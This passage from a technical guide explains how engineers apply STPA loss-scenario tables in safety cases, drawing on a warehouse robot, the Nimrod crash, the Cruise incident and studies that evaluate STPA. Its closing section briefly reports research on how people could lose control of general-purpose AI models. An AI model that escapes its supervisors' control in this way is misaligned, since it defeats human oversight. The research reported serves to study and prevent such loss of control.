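The United Kingdom, which supported the UN rules, has its own guidance for people who review safety cases. This includes the *Safety Case Framework* (2021) from Zenzic, an organisation that promotes self-driving vehicles. Its list of abbreviations includes STPA, FMEA, fault tree analysis and other methods, as well as ALARP, the British principle that risk should be "as low as reasonably practicable". The record of rejected solutions is the most useful part of the loss-scenario table for that principle, because an assessor will want to know why the team did not do more. The guidance is older than the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, so a manufacturer should not treat it as current approval law.

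The United States had no federal safety rule for automated driving systems in force in May 2026, according to Inside Global Tech. NHTSA has since started updating its voluntary guidance and is taking comments until 31 July 2027. GlobalAutoRegs lists the safety case as one of the possible chapters.

### Adding the ratings that ISO 26262 needs

Manufacturers also work to technical standards. ISO 26262 deals with hazards caused by malfunctions in a road vehicle's electrical and electronic systems. Engineers following it carry out a hazard analysis and risk assessment (HARA), in which they rate each hazardous event for three things:

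- **Severity:** how badly it could hurt someone, up to S3 for life-threatening or fatal injuries.
- **Exposure:** how often the vehicle is in the situation concerned, up to E4 for high probability.
- **Controllability:** how easily someone could prevent the harm, from C0 for simple to C3 for difficult or impossible.

Together, the ratings determine an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL) from A to D, where D has the strictest requirements. STPA does not produce any of these ratings.

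Abdulkhaleq, Wagner and colleagues (2017), in *Using STPA in Compliance with ISO 26262 for Developing a Safe Architecture*, worked out how to combine the two methods during a project on a fully automated vehicle at Continental, a German automotive company. They passed results back and forth:

1. The first part of STPA gave them accidents, hazards and a control structure. The control structure also helped to define the "item", the system to which ISO 26262 applies.
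2. In the HARA, they combined the hazards with driving situations, added the ratings and wrote a safety goal for each hazardous event.
3. They used the events and situations as contexts for unsafe control actions. The situations also supplied values for the process model, such as "highway" or "parking" for the type of road.
4. They wrote causal scenarios and turned them into safety requirements for the design.

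The analysis identified 24 accidents, 176 hazards, 27 unsafe control actions and 129 unsafe scenarios. One hazard was that the vehicle loses steering control because it receives a wrong torque value. Abdulkhaleq and colleagues rated its severity S3 and the exposure to highway driving E3, or medium. They chose C3 for controllability because nobody in a fully automated vehicle is expected to take over. These ratings give ASIL C, and the safety goal was that the vehicle must not lose steering control on a highway.

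Under the standard's scheme, an exposure rating of E4 would have raised the level to D, and E4 is arguably the right rating for a vehicle that drives mostly on highways. Every hazardous event received C3, so the controllability rating did not distinguish between hazards.

Leveson and Thomas's objection to guessing likelihoods applies less to exposure, which an operator can measure. In a loss-scenario table, the ratings belong with the hazardous event, so that all scenarios leading to it share them. If a team rated each scenario separately, it would soon be estimating the likelihood of software flaws again.

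An assessor could still question the record from the Continental project. The steering hazard includes its own cause, the wrong torque value, so analysts may neglect other ways of losing control. One UCA is that the driving software gives no valid trajectory to the motion controller while the vehicle is travelling too fast on a highway. In the example scenario, the software receives wrong signals from a remote server because communication is poor. The resulting constraint is that the software must receive correct data "without delay", but this gives testers no time limit, and the software cannot control what reaches it. A better requirement would have the vehicle slow down and stop if it received no valid data for a stated number of milliseconds.

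Abdulkhaleq and colleagues used the 2011 edition of ISO 26262, which ISO replaced in 2018. They found that the standard did not clearly specify which safety analysis methods to use, and concluded that STPA could complement the HARA but not replace its risk assessment. They also warned that turning STPA results into an ISO 26262 safety concept takes considerable expertise in both STPA and the standard.

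### Hazards without a malfunction, and the wider safety case

ISO 26262 does not cover the hazards that ISO 21448 addresses. According to the introduction to ISO 21448 (ISO, 2022), acceptable safety requires the absence of unreasonable risk from both failures and insufficiencies. A team can prepare for both standards by marking each causal factor as a failure, a specification insufficiency or a performance insufficiency. Readers would then see at once that the robot's record contains no failures. Triggering conditions, such as the kneeling worker in LS-5, should have their own mark because testers need to reproduce them.

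UL 4600, a standard for evaluating autonomous products, is built around the safety case and leaves the choice of analysis method to the developer. *Developing Safety Case for Automated Driving following UL 4600 & ISO 5083* (Mudunuri, Almasri and Fan, 2026) combines it with ISO 5083, a standard for automated driving, and argues that the combination helps manufacturers demonstrate that the risk is acceptable and maintain safety throughout the system's life. An entry of "closed" in the hazard record's status column would not be enough to maintain safety, since it doesn't show when the decision should be reviewed.

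SAE International, an engineering society, publishes J3187, a recommended practice on using STPA for road vehicles. It can help a team show that it applied the method properly, but that does not by itself show that the vehicle is safe.

### York's guidance and a quarry full of machines

The University of York publishes guidance called SACE for assuring autonomous systems in complex environments. Its users define how a system interacts with its surroundings, analyse the system's decisions and identify hazardous scenarios. They validate those scenarios before defining a safe operating concept and safety requirements.

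The robot's table has no place to record that validation. Its evidence column holds tests of mitigations, such as the 200 dust tests, but an assessor following SACE would also ask who checked that the scenarios were right. For LS-2, a warehouse worker could confirm that loads overhang the scanner, and the team could record the worker's name and the date.

York also hosts Baumgart and Punnekkat's guidance on driverless quarry haulers, which applies STPA to mobile machinery. For fleets, they recommend also checking whether all the machines and their controllers have the same information about the current state of the site, whether messages that each look correct could leave two systems waiting for each other, and whether a machine can reach its safe state from wherever it is. They suggest doing these checks with Petri nets, which are diagrams for tracking how several connected systems change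 state. A team could enter the results as evidence and record the state of each machine in the scenario sentence.

Like ISO 26262, the US defence equipment standard MIL-STD-882E calls for ratings that STPA does not supply.

### Which columns an assessor would open

| Document | Place of STPA | Most relevant columns |
|---|---|---|
| EU Regulation 2022/1426 | Named as an option | Class, requirement and evidence, with the software version tested |
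| UN rules on automated driving | Summaries name no method | Scenario sentence, assumptions and evidence |
| ISO 26262 | Can support the HARA, according to Abdulkhaleq and colleagues | UCA and hazard links, requirement, and added ASIL ratings |
| ISO 21448 | Yang and colleagues propose it for finding unknown hazards | Causal factors and assumptions |
| UL 4600 | Method left open | Assumptions, decision and reason, and evidence |
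| Zenzic's British guidance | Listed beside other methods | Recommended solutions, and decision and reason |
| York's guidance | Used in the quarry example | Scenario sentence and requirement, with an added record of validation |

None of the 12 columns is for comparing the system with human drivers. Under the EU regulation, a manufacturer must show that its system does not increase risk compared with manually driven vehicles, both overall and in each safety-relevant scenario. Suppose an assessor asked for the same comparison for the robot in LS-4. A truck driven by a person would also take longer to stop on a wet floor, but the driver might see the water and slow down first. The team's planned stopping test would measure only the robot, so the team would also have to observe how fast people drive through the same aisle when the floor is wet.

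## Reviewing the record and keeping it current

An approval authority that makes spot checks sees only a few rows of a hazard record, and a warehouse robot may never need approval from such an authority. The main check then has to come from a reviewer who took no part in the analysis. That reviewer will rarely have time to read the whole record, so they need to choose which parts to read.

### An order for the review

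1. Before reading the team's scenarios, write down a few ways the system could hurt someone.
2. Choose a sample of UCAs and read every scenario filed under them.
3. Check that each UCA has scenarios in all four classes, or a reason for any empty class.
4. Follow a few rows down to the raw evidence, then follow other pieces of evidence up to the loss.
5. Try to break the assumptions.

The reviewer first spends an hour with the control structure, listing loss scenarios. This has to happen before the reviewer reads the team's scenarios, because someone who has read them will tend to think of the same ones. The table should contain every item on the reviewer's list or a reason for leaving it out.

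In a small record like the robot's, the reviewer can read all the UCAs. Suppose a larger record has 80, and eight of them have badly written scenarios. A random sample of 10 has a 67% chance of including at least one of the eight, and a sample of 20 has a 91% chance. If only one UCA has bad scenarios, a sample of 20 has a 25% chance of including it. Random sampling will therefore usually reveal careless habits but can easily miss a single dangerous mistake, so the reviewer should also check the UCAs that could do the most harm.

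A query can list the empty classes, so the reviewer can spend their time reading the filled ones. Those still need reading because the query would accept a template sentence with no cause added. One test is to ask an engineer who has not seen the row Thomas's question of why the controller would make this decision. If the engineer's answer is not in the table, the team probably stopped too early.

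The reviewer might start the downward trace from LS-1, the dust filter. The reviewer opens the log of the 200 dust tests, counts the runs, finds the slowest one and checks which version of the filter it used. If the numbering jumps from run 140 to run 152, someone should account for the 11 runs in between. The reviewer should then go to the warehouse and watch the robot. The Office for Nuclear Regulation's *The Purpose, Scope, and Content of Safety Cases* (2022), a guide for British nuclear inspectors, includes a former railway inspector's complaint that audits "tended to chase paper trails" instead of checking what was happening in practice.

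The upward trace finds evidence that does not support the claim it appears to support. For example, the robot's one-week speed log is little evidence that it keeps to its speed limit in shared aisles if it spent that week in an aisle too crowded for it to exceed the limit.

The reviewer tests an assumption by working out how wrong it can be before someone gets hurt. Assumption A-2 is that the brakes act at once. At 1.5 m/s on a wet floor, the brakes must take hold within 0.71 s of a person entering the field. The controller may use 0.4 s of this in dusty air and the network 0.2 s, which leaves about 0.11 s for the brakes. Brakes that took 0.15 s to grip would therefore cause a collision, even if every other part met its requirement.

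As a document grows, writers can also start to treat assumptions as facts. In an example from the Office for Nuclear Regulation, someone assumes early on that two safety systems are far enough apart for fire safety, and later sections present this as established. The reviewer can find where an assumption first appears and check whether anyone has added evidence since.

### How common faults look on the page

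The entries below are invented, but each would look respectable in a long table.

| Fault | Example entry | What the reviewer should ask |
|---|---|---|
| Single factor posing as a scenario | "Scanner fault" | What does the controller then believe, and what does it do? |
| Unfinished "why" | "The controller gives Stop late because its process model is wrong" | What made the process model wrong? |
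| Solution that restates the constraint | "Ensure that the controller gives Stop on time" | What would an engineer change on Monday morning? |
| Row closed on a promise | "Closed: brake test planned for the next release" | Where is the result? |
| Training offered for a design flaw | "Remind supervisors to check the video carefully" | Would a careful supervisor have made the same mistake? |
| One mitigation counted many times | "Speed limit" beside six scenarios | How many of these rows would reopen if the limit failed? |

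The fourth fault is easy to search for, because closed rows should not contain phrases such as "will", "planned" or "to be confirmed". The Office for Nuclear Regulation describes a larger version, in which a team moves unsolved problems into a forward action plan with uncertain dates. A third status between "open" and "closed" makes this fault harder to commit. The British Ministry of Defence's *Hazard Log* has separate statuses for newly opened records, records awaiting confirmation of their mitigation, and records whose risk is as low as reasonably practicable.

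To find the last fault, the reviewer sorts the table by mitigation instead of by scenario. A speed limit listed for six scenarios may be a good solution to all of them, but it is only one safeguard. If the robot enforces the limit with a single wheel-speed sensor and that sensor reads low, the safeguard fails in all six scenarios at once.

The reviewer should also count how often expert judgement went against the design. According to the Office for Nuclear Regulation, judgement usually supports the claim and seldom leads to further work. If a record has 40 expert judgements and all of them favour the design, the experts may have known which answer the project team wanted.

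### The Nimrod hazard log

Several of these faults appear in the safety case for the Nimrod, the British aircraft that caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006. Charles Haddon-Cave investigated the crash in *The Nimrod Review* (2009). The manufacturer, BAE Systems, carried out the first two phases of the safety case, and a Ministry of Defence project team carried out the third. QinetiQ was the independent adviser. The work took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to a passage quoted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*.

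Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230* reprints the review's executive summary. BAE Systems left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified". Hazard H73, the risk of a fire around a hot-air duct, was both. At handover meetings in 2004, BAE Systems gave the impression that it had finished the task and deliberately did not disclose how many hazards remained. QinetiQ signed off the work without reading any of the reports. The project team also signed it off, without reading the reports carefully, and later rated H73 "Tolerable". On 2 September 2006, fuel ignited at the duct and all 14 people on board died.

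Haddon-Cave had no doubt about the duct. But most of the wreckage had disappeared, so he could identify only the most likely source of the fuel, an overflow during air-to-air refuelling.

Anyone could have counted the open hazards in minutes, but the count would have helped only if someone had been required to check it before signing. The "Tolerable" rating was worse than leaving the gap, because people would at least have had a reason to ask about an open hazard.

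Many of the entries were also wrong. In its *Manual of Air System Safety Cases*, the Military Aviation Authority, which regulates British military aircraft, compares the Nimrod safety case with the actual aircraft.

| Entry in the safety case | Real aircraft |
|---|---|
| A fire detection and suppression system protected the zone | The zone had neither |
| The hot-air duct was in use only during engine start | It was routinely in use throughout the flight |
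| Insulation kept the outside of the duct cooler than the air inside | The insulation had gaps, was missing in places and was in poor condition in others |
| A fuel coupling would leak once in a million flying hours | Couplings leaked 30 times a year in 1988 and about once a fortnight by 2006 |

If the leak rate covered all the couplings on an aircraft combined, a leak every fortnight would have required about 3,000 aircraft flying day and night. People who flew or repaired Nimrods could have corrected such entries in the original safety case. But operators at the Kinloss air base did not know it existed, and only one computer terminal, at a BAE Systems site, gave full access to it.

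Haddon-Cave concluded that a careful safety case would have prevented the crash. Nobody can prove this, but the team had evidence it could have followed up. The same kind of duct ruptured on another Nimrod in November 2004, before the safety case was finished. Crews also knew that fuel could escape from a valve during refuelling, run back along the fuselage and re-enter through joints and seals.

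Haddon-Cave made 84 recommendations. In a 2013 speech, published as the Judiciary of England and Wales' *“Piper 25” Oil & Gas UK Conference*, he said the government had accepted almost all of them. One recommendation was to bring safety cases back in-house and rename them "Risk Cases".

The Military Aviation Authority also warns teams against claiming in a diagram that they have acceptably mitigated all identified hazards and then citing the hazard log as proof. This seems to conflict with the Ministry of Defence's *SMP11. Hazard Log*, which makes the log the primary source of the safety argument. A team can follow both by taking the facts from the log and recording separately why each mitigation is good enough.

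### Turning assumptions into indicators

The Nimrod's leak rate was an assumption that someone could have checked against the maintenance records at any time. Leveson and Thomas's handbook has a chapter on leading indicators, which are signs that risk is increasing. A team can derive its own indicators by asking, for each assumption in the table, what someone would notice if it stopped being true.

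| Assumption | Indicator | When to act |
|---|---|---|
| A-2: the brakes act at once | Time between the brakes receiving the Stop command and the robot starting to slow | Over 0.05 s |
| A-4: the floor allows braking of at least 1.2 m/s² | Braking measured at every stop | Below 1.2 m/s² |
| Nobody covers the scanner | False stops per shift | A sudden drop with no change in dust |
| Supervisors seldom override a stop | Override commands per shift | Twice the average during the trial |

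Each limit should leave time to respond. On a wet floor, a brake delay of 0.11 s would use up the robot's margin, so the alert comes at 0.05 s. The third indicator, a drop in false stops, may mean that someone has covered the scanner, even though it looks like an improvement.

Indicators taken from the robot's own logs have the same blind spots as the robot. If an overhanging load hides a person and the robot passes 20 cm from them, the log shows a normal trip. The team also needs reports from workers, and should be suspicious of a month without any. Nothing may have happened, or workers may not have reported incidents because the form takes 20 minutes to fill in.

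### What should reopen the analysis

Some changes should send the team back to the table without waiting for an indicator.

| Trigger | What to search for | Example for the robot |
|---|---|---|
| Software update | Evidence from an older version | The dust tests used the old filter |
| New site | Assumptions and limits of the ODD | The new warehouse has a ramp |
| Incident, at this company or elsewhere | Scenarios with the same hazard, and mitigations that should have worked | A robot of another make runs over someone's foot |
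| Indicator past its limit | Every row that lists the assumption | Braking falls to 1.1 m/s² |
| Fixed date | Closed rows that nobody has read for a year | LS-1 |

After a software update, the team follows the links upwards from any evidence that came from the older version and marks each claim along the way as in doubt. For the dust tests, these claims run from CL-7, about the filter's delay, up to CL-1, that the robot is acceptably safe. The team does not have to rewrite them, and it can remove the marks once engineers repeat the tests or show that the update cannot affect the filter.

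A new site can make a sound mitigation inadequate. On a ramp that drops 1 m in every 20 m, gravity reduces the robot's deceleration under braking by about 0.49 m/s², which leaves 0.71 m/s² on a wet floor. With a total delay of 0.6 s, the robot would need about 2.5 m to stop from 1.5 m/s, but the field is only 2.0 m long.

Small changes are harder to catch because each one can pass its own check. The Office for Nuclear Regulation lists the cumulative effect of modifications among the things commonly neglected in safety cases. Suppose that over a year a logging routine adds 0.03 s to the controller's reaction time, a scanner update adds 0.04 s, and a new brake valve takes 0.05 s to open. In dusty air, the controller now reacts in 0.47 s, within its deadline of 0.5 s, and the network still delivers the command within its limit of 0.2 s. But the total delay is 0.72 s, so on a wet floor the robot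 needs 2.02 m to stop and hits the person, even though it meets every written requirement. A running total of all the delays, updated with every change, would reveal this.

A deleted row can't be reopened. The Ministry of Defence's procedure is to close and mark hazards that no longer apply rather than delete them, and to keep the log for the system's whole life.

### The Cruise collision

On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise. The taxi hit her too, stopped, then pulled forward and dragged her about 20 feet (6 m).

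The engineering firm Exponent investigated the technical causes and found that the taxi had accurately detected and tracked both the pedestrian and the other car before the impact, according to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024). Carrier Management (2024) reported that the taxi could not have predicted the first collision but could have made an emergency stop and stayed where it was after the second. Instead, it misclassified the frontal impact as a side impact and began pulling over to the kerb. Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* adds that Exponent found no problem with the sensors or the vehicle's maintenance.

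In STPA terms, the unsafe control action is the driving system's command to pull over when a person is under the car. The process model contained a side impact and, presumably, no person in the way. Pulling over after a minor collision is normally a mitigation, since it gets the car and its passengers out of traffic. An ordinary loss-scenario table for such a car would have rows like those below, and the collision would reopen all of them.

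| Row to reopen | Exponent's finding | What the team should check |
|---|---|---|
| Mitigation: pull over after a minor collision | The car moved with a person underneath | The assumption that nobody is touching the car |
| Controller: wrong interpretation of an impact | A side camera showed her feet and lower legs, which the system briefly detected but did not classify or track | Why the detection did not prevent the manoeuvre |
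| Feedback: poor view close to the car | Most of her body was out of view of the lidar, a laser sensor that detects objects | Whether any sensor can see under the car |
| Feedback: wrong position | The car did not register that it was already in the lane next to the kerb | Whether a correct position would have prevented the manoeuvre |

A fix that only improved the classification of impacts would leave the other rows open. A broader solution is for the car to stay still after any contact with a person until someone confirms that nobody is underneath. However, a stationary car can block an ambulance, so the team would have to analyse that risk as well.

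Other companies should also treat the collision as a trigger for review. The warehouse robot's team planned for the robot to back away from a person after stopping, which assumes that the person is in front of it and free to move. Someone whose foot was caught under the robot would be in the same position as the pedestrian in San Francisco, so the robot's table needs a new UCA for reversing.

The incident also exposed a problem with feedback to regulators. California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permit on 24 October and said it had learned of the dragging from another agency. The law firm Quinn Emanuel investigated what Cruise had disclosed, and Cruise (2024) filed the firm's report with another state regulator. More than 100 employees knew about the dragging before the company met officials on 3 October. Cruise intended to play the full video at these meetings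 and let it "speak for itself", but in three of them a poor internet connection probably kept officials from seeing it clearly, and nobody from Cruise described the dragging aloud. According to documents that Fortune (2024) describes, early on Cruise told some regulators only that the car had stopped after hitting her.

Quinn Emanuel was working for Cruise and General Motors and did not interview the regulators, so its account of the company's intentions deserves some caution. Whatever the company intended, there was a clear gap in the feedback. A regulator who wrongly believes that a car stopped and stayed still has a false process model and may let the fleet keep driving. The same can happen inside a company if the person who keeps the hazard record hears only the short version of an incident.

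### The person who walks towards the robot

The robot's table still includes assumption A-1, that people stand still. Reviewers can check this against the scanner's log, which records how fast people approach. Suppose the log from a trial shows someone walking towards the robot at 1.0 m/s.

With the shorter dust filter and the lower speed limit, the robot reacts in 0.4 s and brakes from 1.5 m/s in another 0.75 s on a dry floor. It therefore takes 1.15 s to stop, even if the network adds no delay. In that time, the robot and the person close a distance of

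1.5 × 0.4 + 1.5² / (2 × 2.0) + 1.0 × 1.15 = 0.60 + 0.56 + 1.15 = 2.31 m

The field is 2.0 m long. The robot and the person meet 0.9 s after the person enters the field, with the robot still moving at 0.5 m/s. Dust makes little difference, because they would need 2.06 m even in clean air. The recorded assumption was false, so the team has to reopen LS-1.

A speed limit of 1.0 m/s would barely prevent the collision on a dry floor, and the team has to trace the effects of that change too. The 0.5 s deadline in constraint C-1 was also based on people standing still. If the controller took 0.5 s and the network 0.2 s, the robot and the person would need 2.15 m between them, even at the lower speed. The deadline has to fall to 0.4 s, and so do the figures in UCA-1 and claim CL-6. The dust tests remain usable because their longest delay was 0.38 s.

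The team can then replace A-1 with the assumption that people approach at no more than 1.0 m/s. This leaves almost no margin, because with the network at its limit, the robot can handle someone walking at just under 1.05 m/s, and anyone in a hurry will walk faster. Extending the field to 2.5 m would raise the walking speed it can handle to 1.5 m/s on a dry floor.

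## What published analyses show

After reopening LS-1, the robot's team had more calculations to do and a lower speed limit to enforce. A company paying for such work will want to know whether STPA finds dangers that a cheaper or more familiar method would miss. STPA's developers make the boldest claims about this.

### The developers' claims

In their STPA handbook, Leveson and Thomas write that many evaluations have compared STPA with fault trees, failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA) and other older methods. They say that in every one, STPA found all the causal scenarios the older methods found and many more, often involving software or no failure. They also say STPA took much less time and money. They wrote the handbook for practitioners and deliberately left out references, so it gives no counts and does not cite the individual studies. A footnote directs readers to presentations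 from MIT's workshops.

In some of these evaluations, the analysts studied a system without being told that it had already had an accident, and only those using STPA found the cause. Finding the cause of a real accident is a better test of a method than counting the scenarios it produces, but the result can depend on how the organisers chose the accident. The Mars Polar Lander would favour STPA because none of its parts failed, whereas a fault tree would have an equal chance of finding a snapped brake cable. A team that writes 400 scenarios is also more likely to include the right one than a team that writes 40, but engineers would still have to take it seriously among the other 399.

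Thomas similarly claims that the four scenario classes have revealed critical scenarios and causes that people had overlooked in every application. He lists 14 examples from nuclear power, space, aviation, cars, communications and software. Eleven of them, including six student theses, name Thomas, MIT or both, and a twelfth is a collaboration with Google engineers. The other two are a 2021 US Army evaluation and a project at the chip company Qualcomm.

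Analysts often find something new when they examine a system a second time, whatever method they use. Suppose the robot's team spent a week on a fault tree and then a week on Thomas's templates, and found five new causes in the second week. They might have found three of those causes by spending another week on the fault tree. To find out how much the templates added, the company would need a second team to spend both weeks on the fault tree.

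### The aviation authorities' evaluation

*Evaluation of System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) for Improving Aviation Safety* (Thomas and Van Houdt, 2024) summarises a joint effort by civil aviation authorities to learn STPA and judge whether it suits aircraft development, safety assessment and certification. The experts came from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), its European and Brazilian counterparts, NASA and the International Civil Aviation Organization. The two FAA offices responsible for product policy and for flight testing sponsored the work. According to *Regulator Evaluations of STPA in Aviation* (vanHoudt and Thomas, 2025), the FAA's experts included specialists in system safety assessment, human factors and compliance.

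*Safety Analysis of eVTOL Operations based on STPA* (Elizebeth, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports, in its literature review, the group's conclusion that STPA goes beyond current practice in identifying interactions and scenarios that matter to regulators, including in more autonomous aircraft.

These experts knew current practice well and had no obvious stake in a new method, so their opinion carries more weight than the developers' alone. But it is still an opinion. They were learning the method as they judged it, and one of its developers co-wrote the report. The conclusion is also narrower than the handbook's claim, because an authority could agree that STPA adds something to current practice and still insist on a fault tree.

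### Comparisons with older methods

Elizebeth and colleagues cite five published comparisons in which STPA found every cause that the older methods found, plus others involving software and system design. The comparisons covered electronic car brakes, automatic emergency braking, autonomous container handling, a group of mobile robots and automated water-quality management. Several of these researchers also wrote the comparison on car brakes.

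A sixth comparison had a different result, which does not fit the claim that STPA finds everything the older methods find. In 2019, Sulaman and colleagues applied STPA and FMEA to a car's forward collision avoidance system. According to Elizebeth and colleagues' summary, STPA found more software errors, FMEA found more component failures, and Sulaman's team concluded that the two methods complemented each other.

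Part of the difference could come from counting. An FMEA of the warehouse robot might have separate rows for a dirty scanner lens, a loose connector and a failed motor. An STPA analyst could cover all three with one scenario in which the scanner does not report a person. That analyst has missed nothing if the solutions address all three causes. But cleaning the lens will not fix the connector or the motor, so a team that wrote only the broad scenario could leave those two causes untreated.

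The robot's record contains no failure scenarios, which suggests another explanation. Analysts who learn the method from accidents such as the Mars Polar Lander may find other causes more interesting. A short FMEA of the scanner, processor, network and brakes would fill the gap in perhaps a day or two. For a machine with ordinary hardware, using both methods seems wiser than choosing one.

A fair comparison would give separate teams the same documents and the same number of hours. Someone who did not know which team wrote each list would then match the causes across lists and report what each team missed. The total number of causes would matter less than the dangerous ones that only one team found.

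### Robots in warehouses and factories

The case studies closest to the warehouse robot mostly show that people can apply STPA to such machines. In *Case Study Analysis of STPA on an Industrial Cooperative Robot*, Pissoort, Vanoost and colleagues (2023) examined a robot that works beside people and another that moves around by itself. They say real-world examples and practical guidance are still hard to find. To help other teams start, they offer a list of losses and hazards for autonomous mobile systems and a more systematic way to structure some of the steps.

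They also discuss difficulties, including vocabulary. For the invented robot, "stop" could mean that the controller has given the command, that the brakes have engaged, or that the robot is at rest. In LS-8, the wheels lock on a wet floor and a person is hurt because the controller assumes that the robot is at rest once the brakes have engaged. A team that didn't distinguish these meanings might miss that scenario.

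Pissoort and colleagues also distinguish analysing a new system from analysing an existing one. With an existing robot, an engineer can time the dust filter and ask workers whether they cover the scanner. But the company already owns the scanners, so changing them costs more. A third difficulty is building confidence in the results. A ready-made hazard list gives beginners a good start, but they may stop when they reach the end of it. If the list covers collisions but not blocked exits, they may not consider what happens when a robot breaks down in front of a fire door.

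*Applying STPA on Mixed Fleet Factory Scenarios*, by Berger, Buysse and colleagues, including three of the same researchers, uses three scenarios in an autonomous factory. The team wanted to find out whether STPA could help them identify safety concepts for a mixed fleet as well as dangers. This is a harder test than identifying dangers alone, because a team can list many dangers without learning how to run the factory safely.

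The choice of boundary limits what any of these studies can find. *An STPA safety analysis case study of a collaborative robot application* examines a heavy-duty arm on a mobile base but covers only the controller for the base's operating mode. That controller could work correctly while the arm swung a load over the edge of the base and into someone. An analyst would need to include the arm's controller in the same diagram to identify this scenario.

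Fleets are even harder to analyse. *Can STPA be used for a System of Systems* points out that machines individually certified as safe can create new hazards when they work together. According to the University of York's guidance on the quarry haulers, identifying unsafe control actions also takes extra effort.

Results from one robot also may not hold for another, so a team that borrows the idea behind a published scenario has to redo the arithmetic. The slides of *Runtime Safety Engineering for AI-Based Mobile* (2026) describe a warehouse robot much like the invented one. It shares its workspace with people around the clock and travels at up to 2.0 m/s, but its laser scanner takes 30 readings a second, compared with 10 for the invented robot. With the faster scanner, a dust filter that waited for four more scans would add 0.13 s instead of 0.4 s. The safety controller would react in 0.43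 s, meet its original deadline and stop the robot after 1.87 m on a dry floor, so LS-1 would no longer lead to a collision with someone standing still.

### Electric aircraft between London and Silverstone

The most detailed case study here concerns electric vertical take-off and landing (eVTOL) aircraft, which are meant to carry a few passengers on short flights. Britain's Civil Aviation Authority and an industry safety group commissioned it because a new form of transport brings unforeseen risks between the organisations involved. Elizebeth and colleagues at the University of Warwick analysed flights from London Heliport to Silverstone with a pilot on board. They treated the aircraft as a black box and focused on the regulator, air traffic control, the operator, the landing sites and the pilot.

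| Result | Number |
|---|---|
| Unsafe control actions | 317 |
| High-priority ones, for which the team looked for causes | 110 |
| Causal factors | 377 |
| Requirements to address those factors | 432 |
| Distinct high-priority requirements | 124 |
| Those missing from current regulations, policies and procedures | 56 |
| Those that also affect existing helicopter flights | 27 |

The last two rows are the most persuasive because specialists checked the requirements against something outside the analysis. They found 27 gaps that also apply to helicopters, which are already in service, so the analysis did more than restate known rules.

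In one scenario, an air traffic controller clears an eVTOL to continue, but another aircraft has strayed from its flight plan and neither the controller nor the eVTOL's crew knows. The diagram helped the analysts see that the control loop gave the controller no way to learn of the deviation. They therefore required a system that monitors aircraft and alerts the controller when one departs from its expected position, height or speed.

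Other requirements are much weaker. One is that the regulator must train its staff "adequately" to review documents, but nobody can tell from this when the training is good enough. Another is for periodic performance reviews of the team that issues notices to pilots. These may be sensible, but an experienced manager could have suggested them without an analysis that identified 317 unsafe control actions.

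The counts also suggest that the search for causes was fairly shallow. The 377 factors average 3.4 for each of the 110 unsafe control actions examined for causes. Thomas's templates would produce four broad scenarios for each action, or 440 in total, before anyone looked for detailed causes. If each factor belongs to only one scenario, at least 63 of the 440 had none. There may be good reasons for some of these gaps. The analysis did not look for causes of the other 207 unsafe control actions.

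The study included no parallel analysis by another method. The 56 gaps show that STPA can find omissions in aviation rules, but a group of helicopter pilots and air traffic controllers using a different checklist might have found many of them too.

### What the work costs

STPA can take little time if a team accepts a partial result. In *STPA for Program Management* (2025), two facilitators and a programme owner analysed how an organisation selects training material on generative AI. They met for about an hour a week for four months and spent about 50 working hours in total. They describe the result as accurate but "not exhaustive". That is reasonable for a training programme, where a missed scenario might waste some money, but a company whose robots can seriously injure someone should expect to spend more time.

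Estimates can easily leave out the time of people outside the core team. Thomas recommends an expert facilitator, a group of practitioners from several disciplines who do most of the work, and specialists who may know little about STPA but must be available when needed. In the eVTOL study, group sessions worked for defining losses and drawing control structures but were less effective for later steps, so the team held separate review sessions with each organisation. Ranking the results took so long that the researchers built a tool to automate it.

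A longer list also creates work after the analysis. If engineers needed an hour to decide what to do about each of the eVTOL study's 432 requirements, they would spend more than eight times as long as the whole 50-hour training analysis. So even if an STPA analysis costs less than one using older methods, the project as a whole could cost more. But an early design change prompted by the analysis could also save more than the analysis cost. A useful comparison would track costs until the system enters service.

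### Whether two teams would find the same scenarios

Thomas lists better repeatability as an advantage of the four classes and says the results depend less on who does the analysis. He gives no measure of agreement between teams.

The templates guarantee some agreement between teams, which raises any measure of agreement that includes the broad scenarios. If two teams start with the same ten unsafe control actions, both will write the same 40 broad scenarios. If each team then finds 60 detailed causes and they share 20, they have 60 of 140 distinct items in common, or 43%. When only the detailed causes are counted, they share 20 of 100, or 20%. The second figure is more useful because engineers act mostly on the detailed causes.

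Elizebeth and colleagues call STPA's subjectivity a significant limitation. When their experts scored the same unsafe control actions for factors such as criticality and likelihood, the scores differed considerably. The researchers used a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeats a calculation many times with randomly varied inputs, to reduce the uncertainty in the ranking. Such a simulation can show how much the disagreement affects the ranking, but not which expert is right. Some reviews of unsafe control actions and causes also relied on one person's view of a whole organisation.

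A template of common causes, matched to the type of unsafe control action and to whether the controller is human or machine, saved effort and made the analysts' results more consistent. Consistency is useful for a reviewer, but if the template has no entry for reflected sunlight, two analysts who use it may agree and both overlook that cause.

*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* accepts that different analysts would plausibly draw different control structures and find different hazards, but argues that STPA and similar methods make these judgements open to audit. This is a fair defence for a safety record, where a reviewer can challenge an analyst's choice of boundary. However, it does not tell a buyer whether a second team would have found something worse.

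### AI models as the controlled process

Researchers have begun to apply STPA to general-purpose AI models. In *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025) focus on how people could lose control of such systems. For a simple case in which people are the controller and the AI is part of the controlled process, they provide a table of prompts that links features of AI, such as working faster than its supervisors, to possible loss scenarios. They also say that Mylius (2025) found that STPA can identify causes in an AI system that less structured methods may miss.

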